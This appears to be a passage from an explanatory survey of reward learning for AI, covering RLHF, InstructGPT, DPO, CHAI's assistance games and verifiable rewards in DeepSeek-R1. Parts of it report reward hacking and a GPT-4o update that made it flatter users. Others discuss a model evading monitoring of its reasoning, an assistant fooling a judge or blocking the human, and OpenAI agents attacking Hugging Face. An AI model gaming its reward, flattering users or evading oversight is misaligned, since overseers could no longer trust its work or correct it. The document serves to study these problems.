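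Some of this gain came from the feedback models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the originals about 65% of the time. The originals are a low standard, since Reddit users wrote them quickly to summarize their own posts. However, the feedback model also wrote good summaries of news articles, with no training on news. They were nearly as good as summaries of similar length from a model trained on news summaries. If the reward had favored quirks of Reddit posts, the model would probably not have done so well on news.

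These results support the aim better than those of 2019. Engineers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People who compared the summaries preferred those optimized for the learned reward to those optimized for ROUGE. The researchers still set the goal, since they defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired labelers because they couldn't make all the comparisons themselves.

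### 2022: InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues moved from one task to a wide range of customer requests. They started with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with up to 175 billion parameters, and used prompts that customers had typed into a test page for the company's models, along with some that labelers wrote. A team of 40 contractors supplied the human data. The supervised step used about 13,000 prompts and the reward model 33,000. Policy training used another 31,000, which needed no human labels.

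The project aimed to train language models that act on the user's intention, and cited DeepMind's 2018 agenda for this goal. The intention included things a user might not ask for explicitly, such as truthful answers. Jan Leike, who had led the DeepMind agenda, was by then a team lead at OpenAI.

Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks that required using only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. It also gave long, hedging answers to simple questions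 and sometimes treated false premises in a prompt as true.

The customers' prompts help explain why the company needed a learned reward. Almost half were requests to write something, such as a story about a bear at the beach, and only 3.5% were requests to classify something. Academic datasets contain more tasks with a known answer, which a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues trained one GPT-3 model on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of such tasks. Each of these models won less than 30% of the time against a comparison model, while InstructGPT won 73% of the time against the same model.

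InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training data. It had therefore learned something more general than the answers people compared. It is hard to tell how much more it learned, because GPT-3 could already do many of these things with careful prompting. InstructGPT may have mostly learned from the feedback when to use abilities it already had.

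The training lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary text prediction into policy training reversed most of the drop.

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to broader "human values". Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of 40 individuals. But a customer who typed a prompt usually had no say in which answer counted as better, whereas in the backflip experiment the people who wanted the behavior also judged it.

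### Direct preference optimization

The pipeline is expensive. It needs several large networks, and the policy has to write new answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from Stanford, found a way to reach the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a reward determines the best policy, the policy also reveals the reward:

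$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is impractical. But $Z(x)$ is the same for all answers to one prompt, and a comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The remaining term is the *implied reward*, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it much more probable than it was at the start.

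In the earlier example, the best policy raised B from 20% to 65% and lowered A from 80% to 35%. The implied rewards are $0.5\ln(0.65/0.2)\approx0.59$ for B and $0.5\ln(0.35/0.8)\approx-0.41$ for A. The difference is 1, as in the original reward.

DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model on it directly. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

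$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference in reward into a probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger for pairs that the implied reward currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO did, and it did at least as well on summaries and short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise credits it with simpler and more stable training.

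DPO does not limit which preferences a model can learn. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in the implied form. But developers lose some practical advantages of a separate reward model:

- They cannot test the goal before they train a policy on it, which was one of DeepMind's arguments for reward modeling. The implied reward can score any answer, but the model that does the scoring is the policy itself.
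- They cannot easily tell a wrong goal from poor training. A policy is always the best one for its own implied reward, so if training goes badly, the implied reward changes too.
- In its basic form, DPO learns only from the recorded pairs. A separate reward model can also score new answers that nobody has compared, though this gives the policy more chances to exploit mistakes.

### Graders and written rules

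By 2025, OpenAI was combining human preferences with other sources of reward. People's ratings still mattered, and that year they contributed to an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. But its o1 models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, also learned from written safety rules. In a method that OpenAI calls *deliberative alignment*, the model learns the rules directly and then reasons about how they apply to a request. In 2017, the labelers' instruction sheets had served the same purpose as these rules. OpenAI reported that o1 both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

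Much of OpenAI's recent discussion is about *graders*, which score a model's work during reinforcement learning. A grader could be a learned reward model, a unit test, or a language model with written instructions. On September 28, 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes requiring developers to document the case that a training run is safe before they continue it.

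The guidelines include several measures to keep the reward sound, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding hacks, use both AI agents and people to find faults in the training data, and tune graders to penalize models that exploit the tests. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so the model does not learn to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

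This resembles the trial and error designers have always used to fix hand-written rewards, and it is far from removing the need to write goal functions.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, as Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This measure would have helped in 2019. Any senior leader reviewing the safety case can also veto the run. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

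Neither The Indian Express nor Bu reports what OpenAI's graders consist of, how much of the reward still comes from human comparisons, how the company weighs those comparisons against written rules and automatic tests, or how often it collects new judgments as a model changes. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI still relies on goals that people can recognize but cannot specify.

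OpenAI does not expect the reward to be enough on its own. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training but accepts that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most deployment settings.

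## CHAI's aim: machines that stay uncertain about the reward

DeepMind and OpenAI both fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train a policy to score highly on it. If the reward model is wrong about something, the policy is not rewarded for finding out. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at CHAI want a machine that stays uncertain about its reward for as long as it operates and keeps learning about it from the people it works for.

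### Russell's three principles

Russell made his case to a general audience in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. If the objective is wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
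2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, including things nobody would think to mention when asking for a cup of coffee. Behavior is just as broad and includes choices, instructions, corrections and writing a reward function.

The second principle is supposed to provide most of the safety. A machine can gain from asking permission only if it is uncertain of its objective, because then it might learn something from the answer. Russell's group used a model called the off-switch game to study whether an uncertain machine would also let people switch it off.

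Under the first principle, the machine's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and it learns what that involves by observing them. This does not mean that the machine should come to want what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that a robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to work out from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, but people don't need the robot to want coffee for itself.

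For the driver who took the toll road 73% of the time, a machine of Russell's kind would keep all three pairs of costs that explained the driver's choices instead of fitting one estimate. It would detect that the three pairs disagree about a route with two tolls, and could then ask the driver or pick a route that is acceptable under all three. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, used the disagreement among their three reward models only to choose questions.

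### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the mathematics in 2016, before the book, as *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), now usually called an *assistance game*. The host of the podcast AXRP (2021), introducing an interview with Hadfield-Menell, also counts the off-switch game and his work on written rewards as work on assistance games.

A CIRL game has two players, a human $H$ and a robot $R$, and consists of

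$$M=\langle \mathcal{S},\{\mathcal{A}^H,\mathcal{A}^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to each player.
- $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ is the probability of the next state, given the current one and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible *reward parameters* $\theta$, and $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward if the true parameters are $\theta$.
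- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ is the probability of each starting state and each $\theta$, which both players know.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

At the start, $s_0$ and $\theta$ are drawn at random, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot cannot use the reward as a signal, because its policy may depend only on the states and actions so far. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected return.

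Because the players share one reward, the human gains by teaching the robot and the robot gains by learning, though the definition mentions neither teaching nor learning. Alan Fern and colleagues had earlier studied a similar model, in which a helper does not know a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player so that the model would include the incentive to teach.

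Economists study a related situation, the *principal–agent problem*, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee who has other interests. Hadfield-Menell (2021) makes the comparison in the title of his dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The robot in a CIRL game has no other interests, so any conflict comes from missing information about $\theta$. If the designers could write down $\theta$, they could program it in. The model therefore leaves out a danger that DeepMind now plans for, in which a system in training learns a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

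### One agent and a hidden variable

Games in which two cooperating players have different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen, and the known methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRL is easier because the only private information is $\theta$. A coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$, can plan for both of them. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if $\theta$ is above 0.5, make paperclips." The human looks up the true $\theta$ and follows the rule. The coordinator is then a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation, which makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard kind of problem for which algorithms exist. Hadfield-Menell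 and colleagues prove that the hidden state of this POMDP has only $|\mathcal{S}|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible values, or 30 if there are 10 states and 3 possible rewards.

They also prove that the players lose nothing if they base their actions only on the current state and the robot's belief $b$, which is a probability for each possible $\theta$. The robot does not need the rest of the history. If it knows the human's policy $\pi^H$, it updates the belief after each human action by Bayes' rule:

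$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\ \propto\ b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

When the human takes an action, the robot gives more probability to the values of $\theta$ under which that action was likely. If the robot's model of how humans choose is wrong, its conclusions about $\theta$ will be wrong too.

The reduced problem can still be enormous, because the coordinator chooses among rules rather than actions. With three human actions and 101 possible values of $\theta$, there are $3^{101}$ rules, or about $10^{48}$, to consider at every step. The reduction also assumes that someone can program both players. People have not agreed on a code with their robots in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality."

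### Paperclips and staples

Most methods for learning from demonstrations assume that the expert performs the task as well as possible, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game about office supplies to show that such demonstrations are not the best way to teach the robot.

The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

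An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 0.5. A robot that sees two staples can conclude only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. It does this even if $\theta$ is really 0.49 and the human likes the two items almost equally.

| Human makes | Reward from the human's items | Robot then makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
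|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a total of 51 whatever $\theta$ is, while if both players make only staples, the total is $92(1-\theta)$. The human should therefore make one of each if $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone makes one of each only when $\theta$ is 0.5.

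This proves the point, but the gain in this game is small because teaching matters only when the human is nearly indifferent. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3.

The example also shows that uncertainty changes what a reward-maximizing robot does only if the robot can still learn something. Once the human has moved, the robot will learn nothing more, so its best policy is the one that suits its *average* estimate of the reward. An unsure robot whose average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.25 makes the same 90 staples as a robot that is certain $\theta$ is 0.25.

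Teaching made more difference in a second test, a grid with several areas of high reward. An expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead computed a demonstration $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward that the demonstration earns. The second penalizes the demonstration for differing from the feature totals $\phi_\theta$ that the robot would expect if it knew the true reward, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. In one case the resulting path visited both good areas. With 500 randomly drawn rewards, a robot that used maximum entropy IRL learned more from these demonstrations than from expert ones on all three of the team's measures. The robot did best when it expected the human to be good but imperfect.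 It learns nothing if it expects random behavior, and expecting perfection doesn't work as well because too many rewards would then explain the same path.

A program generated all the demonstrations, using an exact model of how the robot would interpret them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nonetheless expect experienced users of real systems to start teaching this way, and advise designers to plan for it.

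CIRL also assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start, although people often find out what they like by trying things. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, studied a person who repeatedly picks from a few options and learns from the results which ones are good, while the robot sees only the choices. They again found that a person who does better alone is not always easier to help, since the robot may learn more about what the person has experienced from a less effective strategy.

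### A written reward is evidence too

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to designers who write a reward in code. In *inverse reward design*, the robot uses the written reward to infer which rewards the designer may have meant, and relies on the written one only in situations like those in training.

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what the designer wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory $\xi$. The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

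$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*}\cdot\phi(\xi)\ \big|\ \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is the average *true* reward of a robot that follows the *written* reward in training. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing the reward. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give a probability for each possible $w^*$.

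The exact calculation is impractical because it requires knowing how well every other reward the designer could have written would have worked. In one shortcut, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched an expert behave that way $\beta$ times.

### The robot meets lava

Suppose a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training maps contain dirt, grass and targets. She never thinks about lava, so her reward gives it a weight of 0.

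No trajectory in training touches lava, so the lava total in $\phi(\xi)$ is always 0. The formula multiplies the weight Alice would have wanted for lava by this total, so her written reward is equally probable whatever that weight is. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the weight of 0 that Alice wrote.

For example, suppose the robot thinks the true weight of a lava square is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Reaching the target adds 10 to the reward, and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour takes 8 steps and crosses none.

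| True weight of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 |
| Worst case | −4 | 2 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that does all the inference correctly but then maximizes the average reward also drives through it, for the same reason as in the paperclip game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, and it takes the detour.

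The robot would do better still if it could ask Alice about lava, even if asking reduced its reward by 1. It would take the detour if she said −10 and the direct route otherwise, for an average reward of 7 (8 minus the 1 for asking). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential, because a robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including a pot of gold.

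They tested the cautious version in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. When the robot had a sensor for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It did almost as well with 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to find a weighted sum of sensor readings that matched behavior planned on the classifier's labels, and estimate its uncertainty about the weights.

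In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The robot could not tell which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognized. This is a simple defense against reward hacking, which often exploits two features that occurred together in training but later occur separately.

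No human designers took part, and in the simplest tests a program picked the written reward at random. The method also requires the robot to know which situations the designer had in mind and to have a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants.

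People also leave evidence of their preferences in the world. A vase is easy to knock over and impossible to restore, so an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that somebody has been taking care not to break it. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that such evidence is especially useful for learning what *not* to change, which designers tend to leave out. A robot that maximized a reward learned only in this way would try to leave everything as it found it. Shah therefore uses the evidence to form the robot's initial belief in an assistance game, and the robot revises that belief as it observes the person's later behavior.

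### Baking a pie for Alice

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues that a system should learn and act in the same process, rather than learn a reward and then act on it. Rohin Shah, who wrote it with colleagues while he was a doctoral student at CHAI, later led the 2025 DeepMind paper on technical safety.

On the podcast TalkRL, he explains the argument using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie. Alice is at the office and out of reach, and the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If it has to settle the reward before it acts, it must either guess the filling or do nothing until she gets home. But the crust is the same for all three pies. A robot in an assistance game can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and then finish the pie. This plan depends on an answer the robot expects to get later.

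Combining the two jobs also affects which questions the robot asks. A system that only learns Alice's reward function might ask what color she would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed, since both answers would reveal something about her preferences. A robot that also plans its actions can work out that the answers won't affect anything it is likely to do, and can put off such questions until they matter.

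The robot can also learn from what Alice does while it is helping her. If it sees her collecting pie ingredients while it loads the dishwasher, it can fetch the mixing bowl. A system that learns first and acts later could not help until the next time she baked.

Shah and his colleagues prove that learning a reward first is a special case of assistance, in which all the communication comes in one phase and all the action in another. The best assistant is therefore never worse than the best system that learns the reward first. But this compares perfect agents, and the 2020 paper does not address how to build one. A programmer could also tell a simpler robot to make the crust and then ask. With the assistance game, nobody has to foresee the situation, but the planning problem is much harder.

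Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves in use. Training a model on human comparisons could produce one that asks sensible questions and acts on the answers. His argument is about how a finished assistant should behave, so it does not rule out using RLHF to train one.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a much larger game based on Minecraft, where players build with blocks. A human has a blueprint for a house, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the blueprint. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions, though most of the actions are impossible at any given moment. Each correct change to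 a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1.

The assistant can do some useful work with very little information. For example, when the human marks out the edge of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the inside. It needs to know much more about the blueprint to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They paired it with a simulated human, a program trained to imitate people. The assistant could easily build a house when it knew the design in advance, but it hardly helped when it had to guess. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal usually puts blocks in the wrong place and loses points. Its score is also noisy, because it depends on what the human does. The clearest pattern was that placing blocks lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.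 The team tried rewarding it only for its own actions, but warned that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from acting.

AssistanceZero separates the guess about the goal from the choice of action. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. Looking ahead requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth, but here both depend on the hidden blueprint. A neural network therefore makes four predictions from the history of the game:

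- which block type belongs at each location, with a probability for each type;
- what the human will do next;
- how many points the rest of the game will bring;
- which actions look promising for the assistant.

A search procedure uses the predictions to try out sequences of actions and chooses one. After each batch of games, the network trains on what actually happened, including the true blueprints, so it learns to recognize houses from direct examples instead of working them out from a noisy score.

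The team tested each assistant with the same simulated human on 1,000 games with houses that it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the team turned off the search after training and used the network alone to select actions, so the search is needed only for training.

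An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may be useless to a real one, so the team compared eight simulated humans with recordings of five people. Programs that only maximized the reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Programs that imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly, because small mistakes added up. The best partner combined imitation with some planning. With this more capable partner, the assistant cut the number of actions the human took from 245 to 179.

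Finally, real players built the same house five times: once for practice, then once alone and once with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human helper and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate that helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and a player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

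This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but it does not show that they work better than RLHF. The competing model went through only the first, supervised stage of RLHF, using recordings of a human helper from about nine games. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the second stage because a person can hardly judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up.

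### How far this is from a language assistant

The assistant in Minecraft is uncertain about which house the player wants, but the designers fixed what counts as helping when they wrote the rule that scores each block. A player who enjoys placing the roof themselves, or changes their mind halfway through, has preferences that the game does not include. The training also relied on a collection of blueprints and an exact score for each, neither of which exists for most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

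Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to language. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. One language model would simulate the human who has the task, and another would use the description to judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Because the score would cover the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask what the person meant. Standard RLHF usually rates one reply at a time, which discourages such questions.

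They also argue that the assistant would gain less from deception. It could fool the simulated human and still get a low score, because the judge grades it against the real task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of which the human never sees, so the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs that the human hasn't noticed.

The paper does not test this plan, which would bring back a familiar problem. A language model that judges whether a task is complete is a proxy reward, and an assistant trained against it may learn to fool the judge instead of the human. The assistant would be uncertain about the task but would still optimize the judge's score as if it were correct. Hidden tests are harder to game, but they exist only where somebody can write them. Russell's second principle would require the assistant to treat the scoring rule as uncertain too, and AssistanceZero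 does not do this.

### CHAI's work since AssistanceZero

Russell's group has continued to work on the theory. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a human and a robot could come to work well together if nobody programs them both. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues take up a version of this question in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026). They study a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The human knows something about the situation that the assistant doesn't, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. The team measures *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the pair earned and what they would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight.

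They give the first learning algorithms for this setting that provably run efficiently. They also prove that it is hard in general to guarantee more than $1-1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible result. If the two players share a string of random numbers, regret can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible rate. The loss per round then falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in rounds. Both players in these results, including the human, are mathematical models that follow algorithms.

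Shallow Review, a catalog of recent research, lists other work by people from the group under *Assistance games, assistive agents*. Russell and others have studied assistants that interfere with what the human can observe. Anca Dragan, who worked on CIRL and AssistanceZero, also co-wrote *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. An empowering assistant tries to increase a person's ability to get what they want, whatever that is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, a related project, drops the inference that CIRL was built around. Such an assistant doesn't need a list of every possible goal in advance, but designers have to choose how to measure how much a person can achieve.

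## The case for rewards that are written or checked

AlphaGo received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end of the game, so nobody had to say which of two games had gone better. Some researchers want to train AI systems in this way wherever a result can be checked, and to leave human opinion out of the reward.

There is a good case for writing or checking rewards instead of learning them. An automatic check takes little compute and applies the same standard to every attempt. If it rejects an attempt, an engineer can read the rule and find out why. A reward model is a large network fitted to people's judgments, so its errors are harder to find. Training against it for too long can raise its score while true quality falls. Unlike a scoring rule for Go, it also picks up those people's preferences, including a preference for answers that sound good, which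 training can exploit.

Somebody still has to write the rule. Mathewson points out that even in Go it is not always clear when a game has ended and who has won. AlphaGo's designers used the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game and differ from other rule sets only in rare cases. A written rule therefore also depends on human judgment, but people exercise that judgment once, before training, in a form that others can inspect.

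### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration with language models comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which started from a language model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the supervised examples and went straight to reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, meaning rewards that an automatic check computes. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

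- *Accuracy.* In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against a set of test cases.
- *Format.* The model had to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer.

Neither part depends on whether the reasoning is any good. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

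$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format is always right. Then $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, just as the Atari agents learned nothing from Montezuma's Revenge until they had demonstrations to start from. R1-Zero's initial training had included a great deal of mathematics and code, so it sometimes got the answer right and could learn without demonstrations.

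On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. It also scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation. Its answers grew longer as it began to recheck its work, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had rewarded it for rechecking, but it may have picked up the habit from its initial training, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used in that training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

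Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 440,000 hours to check them. It is fairer to compare the check with a reward model, which would also have spared people this work, and DeepSeek had tried both.

### Where DeepSeek still used reward models

DeepSeek says it kept neural reward models out of reasoning training because it had seen models learn to hack them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. Its evidence of hacking is a run with a reward model for helpfulness, in which the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is a single example, but it fits what other laboratories have found.

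However, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make the final model, R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and another written reward, for the proportion of words in the right language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also added two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

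| Test | R1-Zero | Before the final stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The largest gains in the final stage were on open-ended requests, where another language model judges the answers. R1's ArenaHard score is probably inflated, because DeepSeek used that test's judging instructions to produce the training data for its helpfulness model. But real users also liked R1, which shared first place in blind votes on the site Chatbot Arena in January 2025, after an adjustment for style.

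DeepSeek used a fixed reward for tasks with an answer key and a learned reward for other tasks. It says that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that extending its method to such tasks remains an open problem.

### Measured consequences

An answer key limits training to questions that somebody has already answered or can write tests for. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, propose a much wider source of rewards, the measured consequences of an agent's actions. These *grounded rewards* could be exam results for a tutor or the strength of a new material for a scientific agent. They object that in current training an expert usually judges an action before anyone knows its consequences, so the agent cannot discover strategies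 that the expert undervalues.

For Silver and Sutton, a person can still supply a grounded reward if they judge an action after its consequences. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe does not.

The world offers countless signals, and an agent that maximized only one of them would be hard to steer. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal, and that adapts to the user's feedback. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of measurements $g_i$, and the system looks for the weights that leave the user most satisfied:

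$$r_w=\sum_i w_i\,g_i,\qquad w^{*}\in\arg\max_w\ \text{satisfaction}(\pi_w)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy trained on $r_w$. Suppose a user wants to get fitter and the system at first rewards only steps. The agent nags the user to walk at midnight, the user complains, and some of the weight moves from steps to sleep.

Designers have long watched the agent and adjusted its reward. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's feedback guides those adjustments instead of the designer's judgment. The system learns how to weight a fixed set of measurements, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments. The proposal is therefore a form of reward learning, even though Silver and Sutton criticize training on human preferences. Its advantage is that a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning, because most of the training signal comes from the measurements.

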